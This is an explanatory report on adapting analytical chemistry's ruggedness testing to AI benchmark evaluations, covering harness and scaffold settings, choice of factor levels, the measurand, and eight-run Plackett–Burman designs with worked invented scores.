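# Ruggedness Testing of AI Evaluations: Which Test Settings Change the Score

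## What is a ruggedness test, and why would an AI evaluation need one?

A ruggedness test is an experiment in which testers deliberately change a measuring procedure's settings, by amounts likely to occur in ordinary use, to see which changes alter the result. Analytical chemists have run such tests since the 1960s, mostly to find out whether a method will give the same answer in another laboratory. The same idea applies to AI evaluations, because a model's score also comes from a procedure with many settings, and different organisations often choose those settings differently.

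For example, SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability with 500 tasks in which a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a fault, and has to repair the fault. The model needs surrounding software to open files and run commands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently of the model developers, reports that switching this software while keeping the model and tasks the same changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from the same year. An evaluator who wants to compare models has good reason to give them all the same plain software, while one who wants to measure a model's best performance has good reason to use a finished product such as Claude Code. But a reader who sees one figure from each evaluator cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the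 models.

### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model, collects its output and computes the score. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps, by supplying tools, instructions, memory and a rule for stopping. Some writers call the scaffold a harness. The evaluation protocol is the full set of choices about how to test and score a model, apart from the model itself. It includes the harness, the scaffold, all their settings, and decisions such as how often to repeat the test.

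GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, is a good first example because it needs no scaffold. The questions and answers stay the same, but the harness places them in a prompt template, which contains the task instructions. It may also add a system message at the start, a general instruction for the whole exchange. Finally, it sets the sampling parameters, chiefly the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each successive piece of text. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries and found that each used a different combination of these settings for GPQA-Diamond.

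| Library | What the template asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness (one of several templates) | the correct answer, with step-by-step thinking | none | 0.0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | step-by-step thinking, then a last line in a set format | depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | the final answer as a letter | none | 1.0 |
| groq openbench | a last line in a set format | a one-line greeting to a "helpful assistant" | 0.5 |

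The harness then sends the prompt through an API, which lets one program use another. If a model's weights are public, several companies may run it on their own machines, and the evaluator has to pick one of these providers. The request includes a limit on the length of the output, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A timeout ends any request that takes too long, and the harness needs a rule for requests that fail. When Epoch AI compared providers, it allowed ten minutes per response, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

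These settings can determine the score, even though they seem like minor technical details. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and some providers allow fewer. If the output ends before the model states its answer, the harness can't mark it correct, even if the model would have reached the right answer.

Next, the harness extracts the answer, a single letter, from the model's long response. It typically uses a regular expression, a search pattern such as the word "Answer" followed by A, B, C or D. A strict pattern will miss the answer in a response that ends with "so it must be C". Some other benchmarks use a second language model for this step, and the choice of that model can also change the score. Finally, the harness averages the marks over all questions and usually over several repeats of the whole benchmark. Epoch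 AI says 8 to 32 repeats are usual for GPQA-Diamond.

Not all of these settings matter. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions out of 198. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single unchanged set-up varied over a similar range. An evaluator could therefore spend a week on the wording of a template while a token limit distorted the score. To find out which settings matter, evaluators have to vary them and compare the scores.

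Testing agents adds more settings to the list. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes scaffolding design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off computer in which an agent works) among the extra questions of method in agent evaluations. The set of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble.

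*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST, the US government's measurement institute, calls automated benchmarks a common "measurement instrument". If that description is apt, evaluators can learn from people who have spent decades finding out why measurement procedures disagree.

### Origins in analytical chemistry

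Before chemists adopt a new analytical method as a standard, they usually put it through a collaborative test, also called an interlaboratory or round-robin study. Several laboratories receive portions of the same material and the same written instructions, and the organisers compare their results. By the early 1960s, these tests had often been disappointing, because methods that had worked very well for their inventors gave scattered results in other laboratories.

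In October 1962, W. J. Youden, a chemist who had become a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), explained why laboratories using the same method can get different results, and proposed a remedy. He was speaking to the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists (reprinted in Ku, 1969, *Precision Measurement and Calibration*). Youden argued that the laboratory that develops a method takes care never to vary its own equipment and routine, so it doesn't learn what happens when other laboratories do things differently. Suppose the instructions call for acid of concentration 1, but one laboratory mixes a supply that is really 0.95 and another mixes one that is really 1.03. Each laboratory gets consistent results because it keeps using its own bottle, but the two laboratories disagree with each other. The cause is then nearly impossible to trace, since everyone sincerely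 reports having followed the procedure.

Youden's remedy was for the originating laboratory to introduce "minor reasonable variations" itself before anyone else became involved. It might use 110 millilitres of solution instead of 100, wait 40 minutes instead of 30, or open a different lot of reagent. Youden called a procedure "rugged" if its results held up under these changes. If they did not, the laboratory could warn users which condition to watch and how far they could safely depart from it. The testing took little work because the laboratory could vary several settings at once. A balanced plan could examine seven settings in eight determinations, while testing every combination would have taken 128. Youden wanted every procedure to pass this "abuse" before it went to a collaborative test.

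The proposal became routine, and Dejaegher and Vander Heyden (2006), in *Robustness Tests*, trace the method to a 1975 manual that Youden and E. H. Steiner wrote for the same association, by then renamed the Association of Official Analytical Chemists (AOAC). ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for industry, covers the method in standard E1169, *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2021, renewed in 2026). The standard says the test should identify the factors that strongly influence a measurement and estimate how closely users need to control them. A factor is any setting that the test deliberately varies. ASTM recommends using a single laboratory and uniform material, so that only the factors change. ASTM's *Ruggedness Testing* explains why the test should come before a full interlaboratory study. Such a study can be slow and expensive, and without the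 test its participants may not know which variables affect their results.

*Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation* (Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues, 2006) explains that chemists first ran the test just before the interlaboratory study. A method that failed then had to go back to development with most of its budget spent. Chemists now tend to run the test earlier, while they can still change the method cheaply. The same reasoning would favour testing a benchmark's protocol before its release, because a later change to the template or token limit would make new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

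### Definitions, old and new

The best-known definition comes from ICH, the international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. Vander Heyden and colleagues use a version that defines the robustness or ruggedness of a procedure as its "capacity to remain unaffected by small, but deliberate variations in method parameters". ICH has since changed the wording. In Q14, its guideline on developing analytical procedures, ICH (2023) defines robustness as the "capacity to meet the expected performance criteria during normal use", and adds that analysts test it by deliberate variations. For most procedures, ICH expects this testing during development and does not require a repeat during validation. ICH gives the same definition in its validation guideline, Q2(R2), and refers readers to Q14 for details.

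Read strictly, the older definition counts any shift in the result against the procedure, whereas the newer one counts only shifts that take the procedure outside criteria set in advance. The newer definition suits AI evaluation better because a benchmark score rarely comes out exactly the same twice. The evaluator needs to set a tolerance in advance, meaning the largest change in score that would not alter how anyone uses the score.

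ICH has also dropped the word "small" from its definition and now allows that some procedures need wider ranges than others. Both changes also help with AI evaluations, because a change of scaffold is hardly a small variation. Evaluators change scaffolds all the time, and a test that left this out would miss one of the main ways two protocols differ.

Vander Heyden and colleagues, like most guidelines, treat "robustness" and "ruggedness" as synonyms. An older usage, which Dejaegher and Vander Heyden quote from the United States Pharmacopeia, reserves ruggedness for the agreement of results across different laboratories, analysts, instruments and days. The University of Tartu's *Ruggedness, robustness*, part of a course on validating chemical methods, makes a similar distinction. There, robustness concerns the method's internal parameters, such as a flow rate, and ruggedness concerns outside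 influences, such as who does the work and where.

For AI evaluation procedures, "ruggedness" is a more practical term than "robustness" because AI researchers already use "robustness" to mean how well a model copes with unusual or hostile input. Ruggedness can then mean how little an evaluation's result changes when someone deliberately makes small changes to the procedure's settings.

### What a ruggedness test does differently

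Repeating an evaluation with nothing changed measures what ICH calls repeatability, the agreement of results under the same operating conditions over a short time. Results can be highly repeatable and still have a large error. Youden liked to illustrate this with an analyst who measured the carbon content of a pure compound six times. The results lay between 59.09% and 59.27%, with a standard deviation of 0.065 percentage points (Ku includes the figures in the same collection). The true value was 59.55%, so the average was too low by 0.40 percentage points, about six times the standard deviation. More measurements made the same way would not have corrected the error. Similarly, repeating an AI evaluation ten times will give a steadier average, but if the evaluation cuts off long answers, that will affect the score in every repeat.

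A ruggedness test also differs from an attack, in which researchers probe a model with misspelt questions or manipulative instructions to learn about its weaknesses. NAAIMES separates such adversarial "red-team" testing from the ordinary evaluations its guidance covers. A ruggedness test examines the evaluation procedure, using variations that a competent evaluator might make in good faith. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since rewording a question could serve either purpose. A change in the score is evidence about the protocol if another careful evaluator might well have used the new wording, but it is more informative about the model if the wording is deliberately misleading.

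Tuning is the easiest of these activities to confuse with a ruggedness test, because both involve running a procedure under many settings. Someone who tunes keeps the settings that gave the best score and discards the rest, whereas a ruggedness test uses every run to measure how much the results differ. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2002) states that ruggedness tests "do not determine the optimum conditions". An evaluator may need tuning to find out what a model can do, although Epoch AI warns that customising the software for each model risks optimising for the test itself and makes direct comparison difficult. Tuning belongs before the ruggedness test. Youden advised against using the eight-run plan on a procedure that is still being developed, because large changes in several settings seldom act independently.

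### The order of work

Vander Heyden and colleagues divide a ruggedness test into nine steps. They wrote for chemists, but the sequence needs little translation for an AI evaluation:

1. Identify the factors to test, such as the prompt template or the token limit.
2. Define the levels of each factor, which are the values it will take in the test (usually two).
3. Select the experimental design, the plan that assigns a level of every factor to each run.
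4. Define the experimental protocol, meaning the complete set-up of the experiment.
5. Define the responses, the quantities to record: the score, and perhaps also the share of answers that the harness could not read.
6. Carry out the runs and determine the responses.
7. Calculate the effect of each factor, the average response at one level minus the average at the other.
8. Analyse the effects with statistics, graphs or both, to separate real effects from noise.
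9. Draw conclusions that make sense for the subject, and improve the procedure where it needs it.

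## Which settings should be varied, and by how much?

For ruggedness tests in chemistry, Vander Heyden and colleagues advise varying the settings that are most likely to differ between laboratories, analysts or instruments, as long as they could plausibly affect the result. Some of these settings, such as the flow rate of a solvent, appear in the written procedure, while others, such as room temperature, may not. An AI evaluator should look for both kinds. A written protocol will usually include the prompt template and the token limit, but it is less likely to record how busy the provider's servers were, which can determine which requests time out.

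The levels of each setting should differ slightly more than expected in practice. If the result holds at these levels, a tester can reasonably expect it to hold under ordinary variation.

### The chemists' numerical rule

For a factor with a numerical scale, Vander Heyden and colleagues turn this advice into a formula. The tester estimates the uncertainty in a laboratory's setting of the factor, multiplies it by a number k (5 by default), and tests the factor at its nominal level plus and minus the product. Suppose a procedure prescribes a buffer solution of pH 6.8, and a laboratory gets within 0.02 of that 95% of the time. The two levels are then 6.8 − 5 × 0.02 = 6.7 and 6.8 + 5 × 0.02 = 6.9.

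The multiplier, k, allows for differences between laboratories and for sources of error that the estimate left out. It can't be too small, because each test level is uncertain by 0.02. With k = 1, the low level could lie from 6.76 to 6.80 and the high level from 6.80 to 6.84, so the two might coincide. k has to be at least 2 to separate the levels clearly from each other, and at least 3 to separate them from the nominal level. Within those limits, the analyst can choose k. In the guidance's worked example, the pH runs from 6.5 to 7.1.

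Few laboratories have a full estimate of their uncertainties, so the guidance includes a shortcut based on the most obvious source of error in each reading. For example, a chemist prepares a solution of 100 milligrams per litre by dissolving 10 milligrams of a substance in a 100-millilitre flask. The balance is uncertain by 0.1 milligrams, and finding the mass takes two readings, so the mass is uncertain by 0.2 milligrams, or 2%. The flask adds only 0.08%, so the concentration is uncertain by about 2 milligrams per litre. Multiplying this by k = 5 gives 10 milligrams per litre, so the levels are 90 and 110.

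This calculation isn't possible for a factor like the make of a chromatography column, the packed tube that separates the substances in a sample. The tester instead uses the prescribed column as one level and a different make as the other. Vander Heyden and colleagues warn that a test with two columns supports conclusions about only those two, since nobody has shown that they are the extremes among all the columns a laboratory might buy. A third column could give a different result even if these two agree.

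### Where the analogy strains

Like the pH of a buffer, a token limit has a scale and a nominal level, but software sets it exactly. An evaluator who asks for a limit of 32,000 tokens gets that limit every time, so its uncertainty is zero, and varying it by five times its uncertainty would mean not varying it at all. Token limits differ between evaluators because people choose different ones, not because of instrument precision.

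The setting an evaluator requests is not always the setting that takes effect. When Epoch AI compared providers, some cut responses off before they reached the requested limit. In another case, the instruction that tells gpt-oss how much to reason did not reach Amazon's service correctly through an intermediary, and the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. A tester who varied reasoning effort with this setup might have called the evaluation rugged to a setting that never changed. Before concluding that a factor has no effect, it is worth checking the logs to confirm that the setting changed, for instance by comparing output lengths.

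Chemists have faced a similar problem. For a method that prescribes a column temperature of 35 °C, Vander Heyden and colleagues suggest testing a low level of 20 or 25 °C and a high level of about 40 °C, because some laboratories have no column oven and will run the method at room temperature. The interval is asymmetric and can be as wide as 20 degrees, but they argue that a ruggedness test should cover the changes that really happen when a method moves between laboratories. If the developers can rule out room-temperature use, they can return to levels of 30 and 40 °C.

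Time and token limits should be treated the same way. Raising a limit that no response reaches will change nothing, but lowering it far enough will cut answers off. The nominal limit can therefore be the high level, and the low level can be the tightest limit that another evaluator would plausibly use. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on the command line. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they expected the agents to need, then picked settings that did not affect the final scores. They now allow eight hours for every task.

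Prompt templates and scaffolds have no scale on which to measure a change. The number of words two templates share doesn't predict how differently a model will respond to them. For these factors, a "small" change has to mean one that a competent evaluator would plausibly make. This definition fits the purpose of the test, but it leaves a lot to the tester's judgement. A tester could pick two nearly identical templates to show that a benchmark is rugged, or a bizarre one to discredit it.

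### Taking levels from documented practice

One answer is to test only levels that someone has already used. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, applied this rule to five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and related qualities. They required a documented source for every level of every factor and recorded the rules in a time-stamped file so they could not quietly change them after seeing the scores. They allowed a minimal template because the original benchmark papers used one. They excluded levels with more than five worked examples because published work on these benchmarks rarely uses so many.

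They also sorted the levels into a core tier for those with sources in benchmark papers or evaluation software, and a stress tier for those with weaker support. They put a template asking the model to reason step by step in the stress tier because they knew of no paper on these five benchmarks that used one by default. Readers who distrust the stress tier can look at the core results alone.

The rule is better than choosing by taste, but it still requires some judgement. Li and colleagues put a temperature of 0.3 in the core tier, while acknowledging that they chose the value themselves and that no framework uses it as a default. They also say that their set is not a representative sample of what evaluators do. A documented default can be a poor choice, but that is no reason to leave it out, because a ruggedness test needs to cover the settings used to produce the scores that people will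 compare.

Published code for GPQA-Diamond suggests levels for several settings. The default temperatures of the four libraries that Epoch AI compared suggest 0.0 and 1.0. For the system message, the levels could be no message and the one-line greeting. The prompt templates in simple-evals and openbench share the same opening instruction and the same required last line. The main difference is that simple-evals adds a sentence telling the model to think step by step, so using these two templates as levels will show the effect of that sentence. The gpt-oss template differs from both in several ways at once, because it puts its instruction after the question, words it differently and does not require a set last line.

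An evaluator could instead treat the whole library as one factor, with simple-evals as one level and gpt-oss as the other. This would show whether scores from the two are comparable, but not which difference between the libraries caused any gap. Vander Heyden and colleagues describe a similar choice for buffers. A chemist can vary the amounts of acid and salt, or the acidity and ionic strength that result from them. They prefer varying acidity and ionic strength if the aim is to learn as much as possible, because those effects have a physical meaning. A chemist who only wants to know whether the method is robust can vary the amounts of acid and salt, but if either matters, the laboratory will have to control both.

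Running two models through the same library with the same command may change the system message as well as the model. In simple-evals, OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the one-line greeting as their system message, two older Claude models get a long prompt, and reasoning models get no system message.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Most designs for ruggedness tests combine the levels of different factors freely, so every combination has to be possible. In chemistry, for example, a tester can't include both "manufacturer of the column" and "batch of the column material" in one two-level design, because each batch comes from only one manufacturer.

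AI evaluation has a similar problem with scoring. In log-probability or likelihood scoring, a harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each offered answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of extracting a letter from a written answer. The model generates no text, so sampling temperature has no effect. Li and colleagues excluded such combinations as malformed, which removed 24 of 72 possible configurations for most of their benchmarks. The output token limit and the extraction pattern also have no effect under this kind of scoring.

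Other settings can vary, but not independently. In a solvent of 10% methanol, 20% acetonitrile and 70% water-based buffer, the percentages must add up to 100, so choosing the first two determines the third. Vander Heyden and colleagues therefore treat every ingredient except the largest as a factor and let the largest make up the remainder. A model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once, can impose a similar constraint because the prompt and the answer share it. Five long worked examples may leave less room for the answer. The tester can ignore this if the window is large enough for both, but otherwise the apparent effect of the examples may really come from truncated answers.

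The choice of provider can also restrict the token limit. Epoch AI had to drop several providers from its test of gpt-oss 120B because their limits were too low for the benchmark. A design that pairs one of those providers with a high token limit includes impossible runs.

Scaffolds are the hardest setting to vary. Epoch AI points out that a scaffold includes its own prompt templates and sampling parameters and also supplies the tools. In *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle physics problems, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) note that a subscription application may fix the model version, built-in instructions, core tools and handling of earlier text together. Changing one of these in isolation may be impossible. The tester can treat the scaffold as a single factor and accept that its effect has many possible causes, or choose one configurable scaffold and vary the settings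 inside it.

### A list of candidate factors

The table lists eleven factors an evaluator might consider, with two defensible levels for each. The levels are examples, and a tester should replace them with the levels chosen by the evaluators whose scores will be compared.

| Factor | Level − | Level + | Basis | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | set answer format | same, plus "think step by step" | library defaults | a scaffold may impose its own |
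| Worked examples | none | five | common practice | share the context window with the answer |
| Option order | one random order | another random order | judgement | multiple-choice questions only |
| Temperature | 0.0 | 1.0 | library defaults | meaningless with likelihood scoring |
| Output token limit | 32,000 | 128,000 | reported settings | provider must allow both; meaningless with likelihood scoring |
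| Answer extraction | strict pattern | lenient pattern | common practice | meaningless with likelihood scoring |
| Scoring path | written answer | likelihood of each option | common practice | changes what the score measures |
| Tool timeout | 2 minutes per command | 10 minutes per command | judgement | must stay below the limit for the whole task |
| Memory limit | the benchmark's stated limit | three times that limit | judgement | agent tests only |
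| Scaffold | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK | published comparison | brings its own tools, prompts and settings |
| Model provider | the developer's own service | another company running the same weights | common practice | mainly for models with public weights |

The lower token limit is one that gpt-oss 120B exceeds on GPQA-Diamond. The higher one is an optional setting that Terminal-Bench's maintainers left off but think might have helped Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that struggled to stay within its output limit. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares three open-source scaffolds, the two in the table and Goose. Epoch AI's page on Terminal-Bench also lists Goose, along with Terminus and the commercial products Claude Code and Codex CLI, and gives each score for a combination of model and agent. Evaluators thus have at least six scaffolds to choose from, and testing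 two of them shows little about how the other four would affect the score.

The evidence for the memory levels is weaker. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an engineering post from Anthropic, compares Terminal-Bench set-ups with the least and the most computing resources, which is good evidence that memory belongs on the list. But the factor of three is a guess at how much memory another evaluator might give the same tasks.

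No single evaluation needs all eleven factors. GPQA-Diamond, for example, uses no scaffold, tools or sandbox. If the tester also leaves out the scoring path because of its many restrictions, seven factors remain, the number that Youden's plan could examine in eight runs. Answer extraction takes less work to test than the others, because the tester can save the model's responses and apply both patterns to the same text. Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect a similar distinction. The first number goes up when a change to the agent's environment or resources requires running the tasks again, and the second goes up when a change to the marking requires only marking the old output again.

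### Two other lists

Menzo and colleagues name six factors that define an agent evaluation: the task, the scaffolding, the model, the harness, the tools and skills, and the provider. Their "harness" is the program that runs the agent's loop, which this report calls the scaffold. Their "scaffolding" is the material the agent receives for a particular task, such as the prompt, formulas and data files.

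Once translated, the two lists overlap on the provider, the scaffold and the prompt, and differ on almost everything else. The physics framework puts temperature and token limits under "model", and marking under "task". The experimenter records time, memory and cost limits as controls, which count as factors only when they are varied deliberately. This suits researchers who want to know whether a better model or an extra tool improves an agent's work. A ruggedness test instead holds the model and the task fixed, and varies settings that the physics framework mostly doesn't treat as separate factors. The physics list is still a useful check because it includes versions of external programs, which are easy to forget and can change the result of a calculation.

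In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) proposes five groups of factors for testing language-model products in the US Department of Defense: users (including the prompts they write), tasks, documents, the system, and its answers. The suggested levels include novice, mid-career and advanced users; pairs of prompts with and without typing errors; and good and bad scans of documents. O'Brien recommends holding the system fixed during a test and repeating the experiment when it is updated.

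This is almost the reverse of a ruggedness test, since O'Brien varies the people and materials around the product and keeps the software fixed. The design differs because a military evaluator wants to know how well the whole product will serve its users. The software around the model is therefore part of what is being tested, whereas for someone comparing bare models it is part of the measuring procedure. Many of O'Brien's answer factors, such as whether a response is correct or consistent, are outcomes to record, since a tester can't set them in advance.

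O'Brien suggests getting a diagram of the system and treating every component, and every connection between components, as a possible source of factors, a method useful for either purpose. As O'Brien acknowledges, the list soon grows too long to test in full, so it has to be cut according to the conditions of use and the resources available.

### When a change alters what is measured

The hardest choice is deciding which settings define the measurand, the quantity that a measurement is meant to measure, and which are incidental to measuring it. The evaluator has to decide this because a model has no score on GPQA-Diamond apart from some way of asking the questions and marking the answers, whereas Youden's pure compound contained 59.55% carbon whatever the method of analysis. Only changes to the incidental settings can show that a procedure lacks ruggedness.

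Removing an agent's tools, for example, changes the task, because repairing code is a different job when the model can't run it and see the errors. The scores will probably differ, but the difference shows how much the tools help, and it would be odd to attribute it to a fragile test procedure.

The measurand can change even when the task and the marking stay the same. In their physics framework, Menzo and colleagues describe three versions of a problem about detecting a hypothetical particle. In the first, the agent has to construct the complete calculation. In the second, it receives some of the intermediate quantities, and in the third it also receives a validated simulation of the particles that enter the calculation. The final result and the marking scheme are identical in all three, but the agent has much less of the physics to do in the third, so a high score there is evidence of a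 narrower ability.

Scoring likelihoods instead of written answers is a less obvious case, because both methods report the percentage of the same questions answered correctly. Li and colleagues argue that the methods score different things, since one scores text the model produced and the other scores its ranking of fixed options. A model might rank the right option first and still choose the wrong one when it writes its answer. Likelihood methods can also differ from each other. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, one software package ranks the full text of the possible answers, while another ranks only the letters A, B, C and so on. Li and colleagues ran what they call a "measurand check", repeating their analysis separately for written answers and for likelihoods.

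The number of attempts is another setting of this kind. NAAIMES warns that the rule for combining repeated attempts affects what an evaluation measures. Giving credit if any of ten attempts succeeds measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while the average score shows how reliably it does so. Switching off safeguards also changes what a test of dangerous knowledge measures, from what an ordinary user could get out of the model to something closer to what the model knows.

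Whether a setting defines the measurand can also depend on the purpose of the evaluation. NAAIMES says evaluators should always mark different models' outputs in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance. A slight rewording is a fair test of ruggedness if the measurand is performance with one standard prompt. If the measurand is best performance, a clumsy template fails to measure it, and a fairer test compares two prompts, each tuned for the model by a competent evaluator.

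A time limit can be incidental or part of what the score measures. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that leading models rarely or never run out of time with eight hours per task, so a modest change to the limit should be incidental for most models. However, Sonnet 5 sometimes did reach the limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Its score therefore partly reflects how quickly it works. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect speed should include the time limit in the score's definition.

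A benchmark's developers could abuse this distinction by declaring, after finding an embarrassing effect, that the setting had changed the measurand. To guard against that suspicion, they can write down before the first run what the score is supposed to measure and which settings are part of that definition. Changes to those settings can still deserve a separate experiment, particularly when laboratories publish results from different settings under the same benchmark name and readers are likely to compare them.

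## How can eight or twelve runs test many settings at once?

An evaluator can test seven settings by changing them one at a time. The evaluator runs GPQA-Diamond once with every setting at its nominal level, then seven more times, each with one different setting changed, and subtracts the nominal score from each of the other scores. This takes eight runs and the result is easy to explain, but each comparison uses only two of the eight runs.

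This makes the comparisons noisy. Suppose the scores of repeated runs of the same set-up have standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent runs then has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². If σ is 2 percentage points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a real 3-point change would be hard to detect. The nominal run also enters all seven comparisons, so if it scores 2 points too high by chance, all seven changes will look 2 points worse than they are.

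A balanced design uses the same eight runs more efficiently. It changes several settings at once, so that each setting is at its + level in four runs and at its − level in the other four. The effect of a setting is the average score at its + level minus the average score at its − level. Each average has variance σ²/4, so their difference has variance σ²/2. If σ is 2 points, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.4 points, half what it was before. To match this by changing one setting at a time, the evaluator would have to do each of the eight runs four times, for a total of 32. Even the best allocation, with six nominal runs and three runs of each change, would take 27.

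The saving is possible because every run is used to estimate every effect. A run with a high token limit and a strict answer extractor is evidence about both settings. The design is balanced so that the other settings don't distort each comparison. Among the four runs with a high token limit, every other setting is at + twice and at − twice, and the same is true of the four runs with a low limit. If a strict extractor lowers the score by some fixed amount, it lowers both averages equally and doesn't change the difference between them. ASTM notes that statisticians call such a design orthogonal.

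### Building the eight-run design

The tester builds the whole plan from one row of seven signs, + + + − + − −. Each new row comes from shifting every sign in the previous row one place to the right and moving the last sign to the front. Six shifts give seven rows, and an eighth row of all minuses completes the design. The seven columns, A to G, represent the factors.

The last two columns of this table contain invented scores for the example below.

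| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Score, settings act separately | Score, A and C interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 71 | 73 |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 65 | 63 |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | 65 | 63 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 75 | 73 |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | 69 | 71 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | 71 | 73 |
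| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | 75 | 73 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 69 | 71 |

ASTM's 2002 guide credits an equivalent eight-run plan to the statistician F. Yates and says that Youden often used it. The general method came from two English statisticians, Robin Plackett and Peter Burman. *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992) says they developed these designs during the Second World War to study the many variables in developing an anti-aircraft proximity fuse. A Plackett–Burman design has N runs, where N is a multiple of four, and tests up to N − 1 factors.

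For a factor X, the effect is

E(X) = (sum of scores with X at +) ÷ (N/2) − (sum of scores with X at −) ÷ (N/2).

The formula uses all N scores for every factor. Only the signs change from one factor to the next.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator wants to test seven settings of GPQA-Diamond. Setting A is the output token limit, where − means 32,000 and + means 128,000. Setting C is the answer extractor, where − means a lenient pattern and + means a strict one. The list of candidate factors above had the extractor's signs reversed, but the choice of signs is arbitrary for a setting without a numerical scale. The other five settings are the prompt template (B), the temperature (D), the number of worked examples (E), the order of the options (F) and the provider (G).

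Suppose also that only two of these settings matter, and that the score is 70 + 3A − 2C, where A and C are each +1 or −1. Real scores would include noise, which this example leaves out. The eight runs then give 71, 65, 65, 75, 69, 71, 75 and 69.

The token limit is high in runs 1, 4, 6 and 7, which average (71 + 75 + 71 + 75) ÷ 4 = 73. The other four average (65 + 65 + 69 + 69) ÷ 4 = 67, so the effect of the token limit (A) is +6 points. This is twice the 3 in the formula because moving from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. For the extractor, the averages are 68 and 72, so its effect is −4. For the prompt template, they are both 70, so its effect is zero, as are the effects of the other four settings. The evaluator gets the correct effects of all seven settings from eight runs, even though no two runs differ in just one setting.

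The calculation is the same with real data. In an example from ASTM, chemists measured the pH of dilute acid solutions under the same eight-run plan. Adding potassium chloride raised the reading by 0.077, and changing the temperature raised it by 0.041. Adding sodium nitrate and immersing the electrode deeper each appeared to raise it by just under 0.03. Stirring and the waiting time before measurement each changed it by only about 0.001.

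One set of runs can also be used to test effects on several outcomes. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, describe an experiment on extracting microplastics from marine sediment that tested seven factors in eight runs, each repeated five times. None of the factors had a significant effect on the number of fibres recovered, but the amount of sediment and the agitation time affected the number of fragments. An AI evaluator could calculate effects on both the score and the share of answers that the harness could not read. If a setting changed both, it might be affecting the score by changing how many answers the harness could read.

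### How an interaction can look like an effect

The example assumes that the extractor lowers the score by four points at any token limit. In practice, the two settings might well interact. A strict pattern matches only a last line in a set format, which a truncated response won't have, while a lenient pattern may match an answer earlier in the response. If so, the choice of pattern will change the score more when the token limit is low.

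We add +2AC to the formula to describe this situation. With a high token limit, the score is 73 under either pattern. With a low limit, it is 71 under the lenient pattern and 63 under the strict one. The eight runs now give 73, 63, 63, 73, 71, 73, 73 and 71.

The effects of A and C are still +6 and −4. But D, the temperature, now also appears to have an effect of −4, even though it does nothing in this example. The four runs at temperature 1.0 average 68, and the four at temperature 0.0 average 72. An evaluator who saw only these results would conclude that the temperature matters as much as the extractor, and might spend weeks choosing a temperature.

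The error comes from the signs in the table. Multiplying the sign of A by the sign of C in each run gives + − − − + + − +, which is column D with every sign reversed. ASTM defines the size of an interaction as half the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of the other factor. The token limit's effect is 10 points under the strict pattern and 2 under the lenient one, so the interaction is (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4, and it appears in column D as −4. Statisticians call this aliasing, and many chemists call it confounding. No analysis of these eight scores can separate the interaction from the effect of temperature, because temperature 1.0 appears only in runs where A and C have opposite signs.

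Every column has the same problem. Seven factors form 21 pairs, and each pair's interaction is completely mixed with the effect of one of the other five factors, three pairs to a column. Besides AC, column D contains the interactions of the prompt template with the worked examples (BE) and of the option order with the provider (FG). Effects in the same column can cancel each other out, so a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a setting has no effect.

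The pH experiment is ambiguous in a similar way. Electrode depth was in column D, potassium chloride in B and sodium nitrate in E. So the apparent effect of depth could be real, or it could arise because the two salts together raise the reading by less than the sum of their separate effects.

ASTM recommends settling such questions with a foldover, in which the tester adds eight more runs with every sign in the table reversed. In the invented example, the temperature's false effect is +4 in the new runs, so it averages to zero over all sixteen. The effects of A and C are the same in both halves, so averaging does not change them.

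It takes less work to remove the extractor from the design and mark every run's saved responses both strictly and leniently. The token limit then changes the strict scores by 10 points and the lenient scores by 2, which directly shows its interaction with the extractor. The temperature has no effect on either set of scores.

### Resolution

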